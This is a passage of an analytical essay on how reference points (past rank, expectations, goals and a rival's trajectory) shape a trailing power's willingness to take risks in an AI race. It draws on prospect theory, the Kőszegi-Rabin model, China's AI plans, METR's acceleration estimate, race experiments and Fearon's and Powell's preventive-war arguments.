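### Great powers and lost rank

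Taliaferro develops the argument most fully for international politics. His balance-of-risk theory combines prospect theory with defensive realism, the view that states mainly seek security and usually gain little from expansion. It predicts that when a country's standing is below the level its leaders have come to regard as normal, they will accept risky interventions to get back to it. They will also persist when a venture goes badly, since withdrawal would turn a possible loss into a certain one. Taliaferro has applied the theory to several cases, including Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

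The theory explains why leaders might take great risks to regain parity in AI for the sake of rank alone, even if losing it did not endanger their country's survival. A critic can reply that rank is rarely the only thing at stake. A country that falls behind in a militarily useful technology also has ordinary reasons to worry, and those would lead it to take risks whether or not it had ever had parity.

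According to Levy, uneven adaptation leads both sides of a rivalry to regard some of the same ground as their own. Suppose two powers each hold 50 out of 100, and one then rises to 90 while the other falls to 10. If they adapted in the proportions of the Ohio questionnaire, the leader's reference point would be about 78 and the trailing power's about 33. These add up to 111, so any division of the 100 would leave at least one power feeling a loss, and the leader would defend its new lead as hard as the trailing power tried to undo it.

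### Who has had parity to lose

The clearest candidates are firms that once led, as Google did in language-model research before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. They started at or near the top, and many of the people in charge remember it. But partial adaptation may be enough to remove the temptation to gamble. Baucells and colleagues fitted a formula that gives the first of two prices 62% of the weight and the second 38%. With those weights, a power that fell from 50 to 10 would have a reference point of about 35 and would see a guaranteed 40 as a gain. A power that fell from 80 to 10 would have a reference point of about 53 and would see the 40 as a loss, but would still accept it. Even with probability weighting, the gamble in the earlier example is the better option only when the reference point is above 62.5, so only a former leader that had hardly adapted would take it.

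The lag of Chinese AI developers, by contrast, has narrowed at times and widened again, so any parity was either brief or only perceived. For a power that went from 10 to 50 and back to 10, the same formula gives a reference point of about 14, while Gneezy's finding would put it at the peak of 50. The Mannheim evidence is better on this point, and it suggests that brief near-parity has little effect on the reference point. But this evidence comes from share prices, and a national success that people celebrated in the streets might raise the reference point more than a gain they saw on a graph.

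China as a country can also compare its position with a much older one. Its officials describe its rise as a national rejuvenation, a return to the rank it held before its defeats in the nineteenth century. If the history starts with that rank, the Mannheim result implies that it would carry a great deal of weight. But the students were considering a price they had imagined paying minutes before. No experiment of this kind tests a position that nobody alive has held, in a technology that did not exist at the time.

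### Choosing which past to recall

A country has no reference point as definite as the purchase price of a share. A Chinese leader could compare the present with 1820, when China was among the richest powers on earth, with 1949, when it was among the poorest, or with 2023. The present is a loss compared with 1820 and an enormous gain compared with 1949. Leaders may therefore pick the reference point that suits a policy they have already chosen, in which case it helps them sell the policy but doesn't explain why they chose it.

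Defenders of past parity as a reference point can answer that leaders do not freely choose which past to invoke. Schools and museums have already taught everyone some pasts, and a government that has spent decades teaching its citizens about national humiliation may struggle to persuade them that a junior position is good enough. A firm's engineers likewise need no reminder of the year they were ahead. These pasts are easier to invoke than others, and a leader who ignores them is easier for rivals at home to attack.

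This reply shows that some reference points are more available than others, but not that they lead leaders to gamble. The memory of humiliation has been constant in Chinese politics through both cautious and assertive periods, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. Stronger evidence would be leaders speaking of lost parity in private before they chose a risky policy, but not when they chose a safe one.

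Public language is a poor substitute for such records. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked students which selling price would be neither a gain nor a loss, and nearly all of them named the purchase price. Their answers began to reflect other things only when the researchers asked about feeling happy or unhappy. Similarly, a government that speaks of what it has "lost" may be referring to its original position, even though its leaders have already grown used to much of the decline.

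## Comparing with expected standing and declared goals

A power that never had parity can still feel that it has lost something if it had counted on reaching it. Its reference point would then be its expected standing.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, make the fullest case that people judge outcomes against what they recently expected. They note that in almost every experiment cited as evidence that the status quo is the reference point, the subjects had good reason to expect the status quo to continue. A student who receives a mug in a laboratory assumes that she will take it home, so her reluctance to sell it fits either reference point. They argue that where the two differ, expectations generally predict behaviour better. Shopkeepers do not feel a loss when they sell stock, but they do when a sale falls through. Experienced traders of sports cards,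 who are used to parting with new cards, show much less of the endowment effect than beginners do. And a person who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never expected to go, although neither has lost a possession.

The argument matters most for a power that is growing. China's AI capability is far greater than it was ten years ago, so its present position is a gain compared with almost any earlier date. An official who had planned on much more could still see it as a loss.

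### The Kőszegi-Rabin model

In this model, the value of an outcome has two parts. The first is what the outcome is worth in itself, whatever anyone expected. The second is a gain-loss term, which compares the outcome with the expected one. In the simplest version, an outcome x has the following value to someone who expected r:

u(x | r) = x + η(x − r), if x is at least r

u(x | r) = x − ηλ(r − x), if x is below r

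Here η is the weight of the gain-loss term and λ is the degree of loss aversion. With η at 1 and λ at 3, each point above the expected level adds 2 units of value, one for the point itself and one for the pleasant surprise. Each point below it subtracts 4. Overall, losses count twice as much as gains, close to the ratio in the earlier formula.

Suppose two powers both reach 40 on the scale of AI capability used earlier. The power that had planned on 20 values that result at 40 + 20 = 60, while the power that had planned on 60 values it at 40 − 3 × 20 = −20.

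Most powers are less certain than that, so the model allows the reference point to be a range of possible results. A power compares the outcome with each result it thought possible and averages the comparisons, weighted by probability. A power that had expected an even chance of 20 or 60 would value the 40 at 20, halfway between the values for a power certain of 20 and one certain of 60. Although 40 matches its average forecast, it values the outcome at less than 40 because falling short of 60 affects it more than exceeding 20 by the same amount.

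In Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, people judge outcomes against what they recently expected, rather than what they expect now. They give the example of a woman who learns, five minutes before the payment is due, that she will not get $100 she had long expected. She revises her forecast at once but still feels the missing money as a loss. A ministry could likewise cut its forecast on the day a rival releases a much better AI model and still judge its options by the old forecast. How long it would do so is unclear, because the theory does not specify the lag, and Kőszegi and Rabin admit that choosing the right "recent expectations" takes judgement.

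They also assume that expectations are correct on average, which would rule out a government that is too optimistic year after year. But the gain-loss term does not depend on this assumption, and they say it could be combined with any theory of how people form expectations.

### A power that already expects to race

In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin apply the model to gambles and show that expecting a risk makes people less averse to it. The table applies their result to a choice between a guaranteed 40 and a gamble that pays 80 or nothing, with η = 1 and λ = 3.

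| What the power had expected | Chance of winning at which it would switch to the gamble |
|---|---|
| The guaranteed 40 | 67% |
| An even chance of accepting the 40 or racing | 58% |
| To stay at today's 10 | 56% |
| To race | 50% |
| A certain 80 | 50% |

If the power had expected the guaranteed share, accepting it is worth 40. Winning the race would be worth 120 (the 80 plus a gain of 40) and losing it would be worth −120, so racing is better only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. If the power had expected to race with even odds, accepting the 40 feels partly like escaping a defeat and partly like giving up a victory. The second feeling is three times as strong, so accepting is worth 40 + 20 − 60 = 0. Winning and losing are still worth 120 and −120, so a race at even odds is also worth 0.

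A power that has settled on racing therefore values a sure share less than an undecided power does. If the chance of winning is 60%, the settled power would turn down any share below 48, the gamble's average, while the undecided power in the second row would only narrowly prefer racing to accepting 40. When the chance of winning is between 50% and 67%, a power will follow whichever plan it expects to follow, so two powers facing the same odds can choose differently.

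In the model, offers are also more attractive when they come early and bind both sides. If a power commits long before the outcome is known, its choice determines what it will expect. Choosing to race then means hoping for 80 and probably being disappointed, so the chance of winning required to justify racing rises to 81%. Kőszegi and Rabin use the same reasoning to explain why people buy expensive insurance well in advance, though they add that people may not foresee how their expectations will change.

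No figure in the table falls below 50%, the chance at which the gamble's average equals the guaranteed share. In this simple version, expecting to race removes a power's caution but does not make it accept bad odds. Accepting bad odds requires diminishing sensitivity, which this version leaves out. Even with diminishing sensitivity, the earlier formula lowered the figure only to 46% for a power with its reference point at 80.

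Kőszegi and Rabin also find that expectations matter much less when the stakes are very large, because the value of the outcome itself dominates. They calculate what a person with about $1 million would pay to avoid an even chance of winning or losing a given sum. For $100, the answer ranges from $19 to minus $33, depending on what she had expected. The negative figure means she would pay to keep the risk. For $500,000, she would pay between about $128,000 and $136,000 whatever she had expected. The calculation rests on an assumed curve, but it suggests that a government that sees AI as a matter of national survival would think mainly about survival, and that disappointment would add little.

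### What the experiments found

Sprenger (2015), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested whether people become less cautious when a gamble is their starting point. According to a working paper on the experiment, 136 students in San Diego chose between sure sums and gambles for up to $30. One group compared a fixed gamble with a sure sum that rose from row to row. The other compared a fixed sum with a gamble whose chance of winning rose. The students with a fixed gamble were close to neutral about risk, while those with a fixed sum were cautious, with odds of a cautious answer three to four times higher. Expected utility theory and standard prospect theory predict the same attitude to risk in both groups.

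The two results resemble the 50% and 67% in the table, but nobody told the students what to expect. Sprenger infers that they took the fixed option as their reference point because they saw it first. The results also contradict the version of the model in which people foresee the choice and adopt the best plan they can stick to, since that version predicts no difference between the groups. If seeing an option first matters this much, it might help to present the guaranteed share as the fixed option and the race as the one that varies. But a government that has been planning for years probably already has its own idea of which option is fixed.

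*Reference Points and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Falk and colleagues, 2011) studied work instead of gambles. Students in Bonn counted zeros in tables of 150 digits for 20 cents a table and stopped when they liked. Each had an even chance of receiving either these earnings or a fixed payment, and learned which only after stopping. The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60. It did not affect what one more table would earn, and both groups began from the same status quo, so neither standard economic theory nor a status quo reference point predicts a difference. On average, students accumulated €7.37 before stopping in the €3 group and €9.22 in the €7 group.

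Many also stopped at exactly the fixed amount, where the two possible payments were equal and students could not be disappointed. In the €3 group, 15% stopped at €3, compared with 1.7% of the other group. In the €7 group, 16.7% stopped at €7, compared with 3.3%. The researchers checked whether students were just choosing a number they kept seeing. When the payments were reworded so that the figure 3 no longer appeared, 13.3% still stopped at €3. When the figure remained but the payments were changed so that stopping at €3 no longer prevented disappointment, only 3.3% stopped there.

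Higher expectations made the students work harder, but none of them had the option of taking a bigger risk instead. A trailing power that is falling short of its plans can similarly spend more on research and computing before it considers a gamble.

Later experiments were less favourable. Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, gave students different chances of ending up with a mug or a pen but otherwise treated the two objects alike. They found no evidence that expectations alone could produce any of the endowment effect. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues varied expectations about pay in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017), and effort did not rise steadily with them as the theory requires. A repeat of the Bonn experiment with a much larger sample confirmed it only weakly, according to Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged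 Beliefs Over Probabilities?*

Heffetz suggests that an expectation must "sink in" before it becomes a reference point, and that a few minutes in a laboratory may not be long enough. To test this, he had participants watch repeated demonstrations of the probabilities they faced. Behaviour moved toward the theory's predictions in two experiments with mugs and similar goods (480 people in total), but not in two experiments on effort (247 people). If he is right, a national ambition that officials have repeated for years is a better candidate for a reference point than a recent forecast.

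*De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the mixed record. Earlier tests assumed that everyone dislikes losses more than they like equal gains. In two experiments with 1,524 people, the researchers first measured how each person weighed losses against gains, and found that about a quarter gave more weight to gains. The theory predicts that these people will respond to higher expectations in the opposite way, so an average over everyone can hide the effect. After separating the two types, the researchers found strong evidence that expectations serve as reference points, while the averages alone would have shown limited support or none. In one experiment, however, the people who gave more weight to gains responded in the same direction as everyone else, only less strongly, contrary to the theory.

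This result makes the theory more credible but harder to apply. Two of the researchers, Goette and Sprenger, had also worked on the 2017 experiment that found evidence against the theory, which adds some weight to their change of view. But a prediction about a particular government now depends on whether its leaders care more about losses or gains, and researchers can't test those leaders in a laboratory.

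Other evidence weakens the case for expectations. Chapman (2023) found an endowment effect for lotteries among 4,000 American adults, but it had little connection with their loss aversion, which the Kőszegi-Rabin explanation depends on. In a study by Baillon and colleagues, at most a fifth of subjects used a reference point based on expectations. There is thus good evidence that expectations influence the reference point, but not that they determine it entirely.

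### Goals as reference points

A goal can work as a reference point even if nobody expects to reach it. The psychologists Heath, Larrick and Wu argued this in 1999 with an example that Collins retells in *Reference dependence*. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally sets a goal of 31 and Trish a goal of 39, and both stop exhausted at 35. Both have done ten more than usual, but Sally is pleased and Trish is disappointed. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimated value function, Sally's four sit-ups above her goal are worth 3.4, and Trish's shortfall of four is worth −7.6.

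If goals have the same value function as other reference points, people should try hardest just below a goal, where the curve is steepest, and ease off once they pass it. A goal of world leadership also meets the narrow condition for gambling, because it lies at or near the best result any gamble could bring.

Goals and expectations often influence each other, as Collins notes, but they can differ. A company may tell its engineers to build the world's best model within a year while its finance department budgets for third place. A third-place model would then miss the engineers' goal but match the company's expectations.

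### China's dated targets

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI overall by 2020. By 2025, China was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030, it is to lead in theory, technology and applications and be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, rising from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 1 trillion in 2030.

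Whether China is behind this schedule depends on the measure. An average lag of seven months behind the American leaders is hard to reconcile with the goal of leading the world by 2030. But the 2025 goal required a lead only in "some" technologies, and officials can reasonably claim to have met it because Chinese open models are strong.

More recent statements shift the emphasis to China's remaining weaknesses and to spreading AI through the economy. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, two areas the 2017 plan had singled out, and urged officials to face up to the gap. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its "AI Plus" initiative. They call for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent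 society" by 2035. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan referred to seizing the commanding heights in industrial applications of AI.

None of these documents withdraws the 2030 goal, but the new dated targets concern how widely China uses AI rather than where it ranks. A country can reach 90% adoption with models seven months behind the best. If Chinese leaders now judge themselves by adoption, trailing the United States at the frontier need not feel like a loss. A guaranteed share that included access to good models would also help them reach the adoption target.

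The change of wording may be weak evidence of what they privately want, though. Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial plan, after it alarmed Washington, but they kept supporting the industries it covered.

A sceptic can object that the 2030 target was always a slogan. Chinese plans serve to mobilise ministries, provinces and companies, and in 2017 it was easy to promise leadership thirteen years ahead. This objection is serious for the Kőszegi-Rabin model, in which a target counts only to the extent that people expect to reach it. Suppose Chinese leaders gave themselves a 30% chance of reaching 80 and otherwise expected 40. With the numbers used in the table, they would want a 61% chance of winning before they gave up a guaranteed 40. That is closer to the 67% for a power that had expected 40 all along than to the 50% for one that was sure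 of reaching 80.

The objection is weaker against goals, because Trish could be disappointed with 35 sit-ups without having thought 39 likely. For a target to serve as leaders' own reference point, they must have adopted it themselves and not only set it for others. Many provinces followed the 2017 plan with their own AI plans and funding, which shows that officials took it seriously as an instruction, but not that anyone in Beijing would regard second place in 2030 as a failure. Internal forecasts and the treatment of officials whose programmes fell short would be better evidence.

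The 2030 deadline could also change behaviour. Until then, a shortfall is only a paper loss. As the deadline approaches, a risky project that might still deliver leadership on time becomes more attractive to leaders who take the goal seriously. They may also have a preventive motive, a reason to act now because they expect to be weaker later. But Beijing can revise its own targets before they fall due, and the adoption figures for 2030 already give it another way to declare success.

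## Comparing with where a rival is heading

A government can revise its own targets, but it has no such control over a rival's progress. If a trailing power judges itself by where a rival is heading, its reference point rises whenever that rival improves. It can then see its position as a loss even in a year when its own models have improved more than ever before.

One argument for this reference point is that AI capability has no natural unit. A minister learns little from a model's score of 70% on a test without also knowing that the best American model scores 80%. A model's value also depends on its competitors. Customers can switch to a better one, so a system that would have led the market last year may earn very little today, and a military planner wants to know how a system would fare against an opponent's. The comparison is also hard to avoid, because independent testers rank new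 models soon after their release.

Even good news about Chinese AI is often reported as a gap with the US. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals in performance, the smallest gap on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, since a small difference in scores can take many months to close. But they show that a power comparing itself with a rival still has to choose a measure, and that this choice can affect whether its position looks like a gain or a loss.

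### A constant lag in a faster race

The most common measure is the lag in months, which can hide a large change. If capability grows by repeated doubling and the trailing power always reaches a given level a fixed time after the leader, the leader's advantage at any moment is:

leader's capability ÷ trailing power's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

A leader six months ahead has twice the trailing power's capability if capability doubles every six months, and four times if it doubles every three. At the faster pace, a nine-month lead would give it eight times the trailing power's capability.

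The table shows two powers going through such a change. At month 0, the leader's doubling time drops from six months to three. The trailing power stays exactly six months behind, so its progress speeds up only at month 6.

| Month | Leader | Trailing power | Leader's advantage | Trailing power's share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 33% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.8 times | 26% |
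| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 times | 20% |
| 12 | 32 | 8 | 4 times | 20% |

The trailing power becomes eight times as capable within the year, compared with four times in a year at the old pace. Measured against what it held at the start, this is an enormous gain. Its lag in months is unchanged, but it has lost two-fifths of its share of the combined total. The difference in capability between the two powers grows from 1 to 24. It would have grown even without the speed-up, because repeated doubling widens the difference between any two powers that stay the same number of months apart.

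A trailing power that cannot speed up does worse, but its lag in months does not show this at first. The lag stays at six months for the first six months, because the trailing power is still passing levels that the leader reached before accelerating, so an official who watched only the lag would notice the problem half a year late. After a year, the lag is nine months and the leader is 8 times ahead.

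Recent evidence suggests that at least one leading company has sped up. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If capability had been doubling every six months, a rival six months ahead would now be 4 times as capable on METR's central estimate, 2.5 times at the low end and 8 times at the high end.

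This conversion assumes that each point on the index of benchmark results that METR relied on stands for the same proportional improvement. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, which halves the doubling time only if that assumption holds, and nobody has shown that it does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. At 1.4, the leader's advantage would be about 2.6 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

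Forecasts of a rival's progress also differ far more than measurements of its present position. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's report to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own further development, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. A Chinese official who believed the extrapolation would compare China with something far beyond any existing model, while one who expected a bottleneck might think that China's present lag would not get much worse.

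A gamble does not necessarily become more tempting as the rival's expected lead grows. In the earlier example, the power chose between a guaranteed 40 and a 48% chance of 80, and the gamble looked best when the reference point was exactly 80. If the rival is heading for 160, even a win leaves the power 80 behind. With unweighted probabilities, the offer is worth −152.0 and the gamble −152.9, so the offer is again slightly better. Probability weighting raises the gamble's value to about −148, which makes it the better option, but the theory gives no reason to expect the power to grow ever more reckless as the leader pulls away.

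A trailing power that measures itself against the leader can reduce its loss by holding the leader back as well as by improving. The other reference points don't create this temptation. For example, a power that wants to regain its own past position can do so only by improving. If the leader is at 80 and the trailing power at 10, sabotage that cut the leader to 40 would shrink the gap from 70 to 30 while leaving the trailing power at 10.

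### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations have long argued over whether states think this way. Liberal theorists usually assume that states seek absolute gains, which means a state judges an agreement by how much better off it would be, whatever others receive. This leaves a lot of room for cooperation, because trade and shared technology can benefit everyone. Realists expect states to care more about relative gains, or how an agreement would change the balance of power, because no higher authority protects a state from a neighbour that has grown stronger.

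Suppose a trailing power has 10 and the leader has 20. One agreement would raise them to 40 and 160, and another would raise them to 20 and 30. The first quadruples what the trailing power has, but the leader goes from having twice as much to having four times as much. The second only doubles what the trailing power has, but leaves the leader with 1.5 times as much. A power interested in absolute gains would choose the first agreement, and one interested in relative gains would choose the second.

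The wording of a guaranteed share matters for the same reason. A leader might promise to hand over each of its models six months after finishing it. The trailing power would receive a more capable model each time, but if the leader's capability began doubling every three months instead of every six, the trailing power would fall from half of the leader's capability to a quarter, even though the leader had kept its promise. A promise of a fixed fraction of the leader's capability would avoid this relative decline.

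The political scientist Jeffrey Berejikian connects this debate with prospect theory. He argues that a state's sense of gain or loss determines whether it pursues absolute or relative gains, so the same state may care about absolute gains at one time and relative gains at another. The case for using the rival's trajectory as a reference point reverses this order, because the comparison with the leader creates the sense of loss.

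A trailing power's concern about its rank could come from a setback, from a longstanding comparison with its rivals, or from both, and the source affects which remedy would work. Restoring a Chinese company's access to chips might end its concern if the company began to care about its rank only after losing that access. If it had been comparing itself with the American leaders all along, it would still see a loss after getting the chips back.

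### An experimental AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a competitor's progress. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the decisions of 338 people. Each person played a company in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. After each round, both players saw each other's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

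The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an expected length of nine. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

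Only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback at the end, losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected people to play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates were almost the same, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. People in a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, played Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

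When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants were more likely to play Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was about 0.6 in the most detailed models, which means that the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high. For someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time, the probability would rise to about 65%. But in the type of model that the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient was only 0.28 and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

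The evidence on race position is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played Safe, a player's chance of playing Unsafe tended to fall with each step ahead and rise with each step behind. The coefficient of −0.30 was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each participant's first move (p = 0.113). Among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate has the opposite sign. In a simpler model that ignores these combinations of previous moves, people who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe, but the result was not significant. The researchers warn that these associations come from exploratory analysis and do not show what caused each move.

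Even if trailing were firmly linked to Unsafe play, that would not show that a sense of loss caused it, because Unsafe play often paid better. The table shows the expected earnings of a player who makes the same move in every round of a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Unsafe: staying Safe | Rival always Unsafe: matching | Rival always Safe: staying Safe | Rival always Safe: playing Unsafe |
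|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 61.2 | 59 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 27.2 | 59 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 6.8 | 59 | 12.2 |

Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, matching earns 68 × (1 − maximum risk), while staying Safe earns only 5.4 because the player cannot win the prize, so matching is better in all three groups. Against a Safe rival, staying Safe is better when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%. In those two groups, someone who cared only about money and had never thought about losses would have good reason to copy the rival. Formal models of technology races are based on such incentives.

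Players in the 90% group could also start with one Safe move and then copy an Unsafe rival, which left them half a step behind for the rest of the race. They would lose the prize but keep about 16.6 units with no risk of a setback, more than twice the 6.8 from matching the rival throughout. Trailing therefore sometimes earned more than keeping level, which is unlikely to be true for an AI developer. People in this group still played Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, so many of them were not simply maximising their earnings. They may have wanted to win for its own sake or misjudged the risk. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the researchers did not measure what level participants compared themselves with.

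### When a peer earns more

A cleaner test would vary how much someone else receives while keeping the participant's own options the same. Several experiments have done this, and their results conflict.

Linde and Sonnemans (2011), in *Social comparison and risky choices*, paired 126 people in Amsterdam, most of them students. The partners first played a pricing game against each other for ten rounds and saw each other's photographs, which made the comparison more personal. Each then chose repeatedly between a safer and a riskier lottery while the partner received a fixed sum. This sum equalled the most the participant could win in the loss situations and the least they could win in the gain situations.

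One of the riskier lotteries paid €22.40 with a 67% chance and €4.70 otherwise. The safer alternative paid €19.30 or €11.20 with the same chances, and both were worth about €16.60 on average. When the partner received €22.40, the participant could draw level only by winning the riskier lottery. Prospect theory favours a gamble under this narrow condition, where the best possible outcome just reaches the reference point. With unweighted probabilities, the formula gives −9.3 for the riskier lottery and −10.3 for the safer one. When the partner received €4.70, every outcome was a gain or neutral, and the formula gives 8.4 for the riskier lottery and 8.8 for the safer one.

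People did the opposite, choosing the safer lottery about 7 percentage points more often when the partner was ahead. Sixty-one participants were more cautious in the loss situations, 27 were less cautious and 38 showed no overall difference. The effect was modest, since most individual choices did not change, but it appeared in nine of the ten pairs of situations. It did not depend on whether the partners had cooperated or fallen out during the pricing game.

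*Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* (Schwerter, 2013) reports a later experiment in Bonn that found the effect prospect theory predicts. A coin toss assigned one man to receive a fixed sum and another to choose a lottery. The chooser could pick any chance of winning, but a higher chance meant a smaller prize, from about €16.50 for a very unlikely win down to a certain €3. Before choosing, he learned the other man's fixed sum, which was either €8 or €2.

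The 34 men whose peer received €8 chose, on average, a 63% chance of winning about €8. The 33 whose peer received €2 chose, on average, a 73% chance of winning €6.69. Having a richer peer made the men take more risk, but it did not make them accept bad odds. A 61% chance gives the highest average payout in this design, so the men with the richer peer came close to maximizing their expected winnings. The other group gave up some expected money for a better chance of winning.

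Schwerter also checked whether the men had come to expect the sum that the peer received. In a separate experiment with 62 men and no peer, each chooser learned that he would have received €8 or €2 if the coin had landed the other way. This made no significant difference to the risks they took, so the presence of another person seems to have mattered. The 2024 journal version of *Social Reference Points and Risk Taking* reports the same main effect and finds that diminishing sensitivity seems to play an important part in it.

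The results may conflict because a participant who was behind in Amsterdam could at best draw level, while one in Bonn could overtake a peer with €8 by choosing a long shot. If the chance to get ahead attracts people, a trailing AI company would be more tempted by a project that might put it in first place than by one that could only match the leader. Prospect theory with the leader as the reference point predicts the reverse, because loss aversion makes a gamble that could end on either side of that point less attractive. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The Bonn participants were all men, and each chose one lottery for himself after learning what a stranger would receive, while the Amsterdam participants made 42 choices alongside someone they had just played against.

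People may also use two reference points at once. In *Double Reference Points*, Lu, Xie and colleagues call the research on social comparison and risk inconsistent and propose that people judge an outcome against both their own financial reference point and what others have. In the Amsterdam experiment, every lottery paid a positive amount, so a participant who was losing to the partner was still gaining money, and ordinary caution about gains could have outweighed the effect of the comparison. Similarly, a trailing power whose models improve every few months is ahead of where it was but still behind its rival.

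The largest of these studies suggests that whether seeing a ranking leads people who are behind to take more risk depends on who is choosing. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. In the first, 252 professionals divided money between a safe and a risky asset over eight periods. Some saw only their own results, and others also saw an anonymous ranking of their performance among their peers. The ranking had no effect on pay, yet professionals doing badly took significantly more risk when they could see it. Students doing badly took more risk only when the ranking determined their pay.

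The unpaid ranking separates the effect of comparison from that of material incentives, which the AI race experiment could not do. It is therefore the best evidence here that falling behind a rival can make people take risks even when they earn nothing by catching up. Kirchler and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they described the choices as abstract lotteries instead of investments. They suggest that professionals bring into the laboratory the habits of an industry full of rankings and awards. Managers of AI companies are also constantly ranked in public, so the professionals are probably a better guide to their behaviour than the students. Government officials have less in common with either group.

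## The case that risk-taking by a trailing power needs no reference point

The finance professionals took more risk to climb a ranking that paid them nothing, whereas a trailing power usually has much to gain by climbing. Rationalists, who explain choices by payoffs, odds and what others are likely to do, argue that these can make a gamble sensible for a power with no sense of loss.

### Acting before the balance shifts

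The most important of these reasons is the preventive motive, which comes from expecting to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon notes that war is destructive, so two governments that agree on its likely result could both do better by dividing the stakes in the same proportions without fighting. He finds two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. Each may have private information about its strength or resolve and an incentive to mislead the other. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both prefer a deal to war but one will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce the deal.

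Preventive war belongs to the second kind of failure. A rising state would like to promise moderation, but once it is strong it can demand more, and the weaker state will have to give in. In Fearon's account, the declining state fights because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect to be attacked. This argument holds even if the two states understand each other perfectly.

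Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple test. A state that cares enough about the future will fight now if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in its rival's chance of winning if the state waits, and d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys.

Suppose a trailing power would have a 40% chance of winning a war today but only 10% once the leader has deployed its next AI systems, and that war destroys a fifth of the stakes. Fighting now is worth 32 out of 100 on average to the trailing power and 48 to the leader, so both would do better with a guaranteed split of 40 for the trailing power and 60 for the leader. But when the leader's chance of winning reaches 90%, war will be worth 72 to it, so it will no longer accept 60. The trailing power could then keep at most 28, which is less than the 32 it expects from fighting now, so it fights.

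If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the trailing power gains from fighting only if the leader's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of the stakes or more, no shift is large enough to make fighting worthwhile. The speed of the shift matters too, because a slow change lets the two sides adjust their bargain step by step.

Fearon thought that risk-seeking states might have no bargain that they both preferred to war. Powell replies that they could draw lots with the same odds as war and avoid the destruction. Prospect theory might therefore explain why a state with a sense of loss wants a gamble, but it doesn't explain why the state would choose a destructive one. To choose war, the state must also doubt that the other side would honour the draw.

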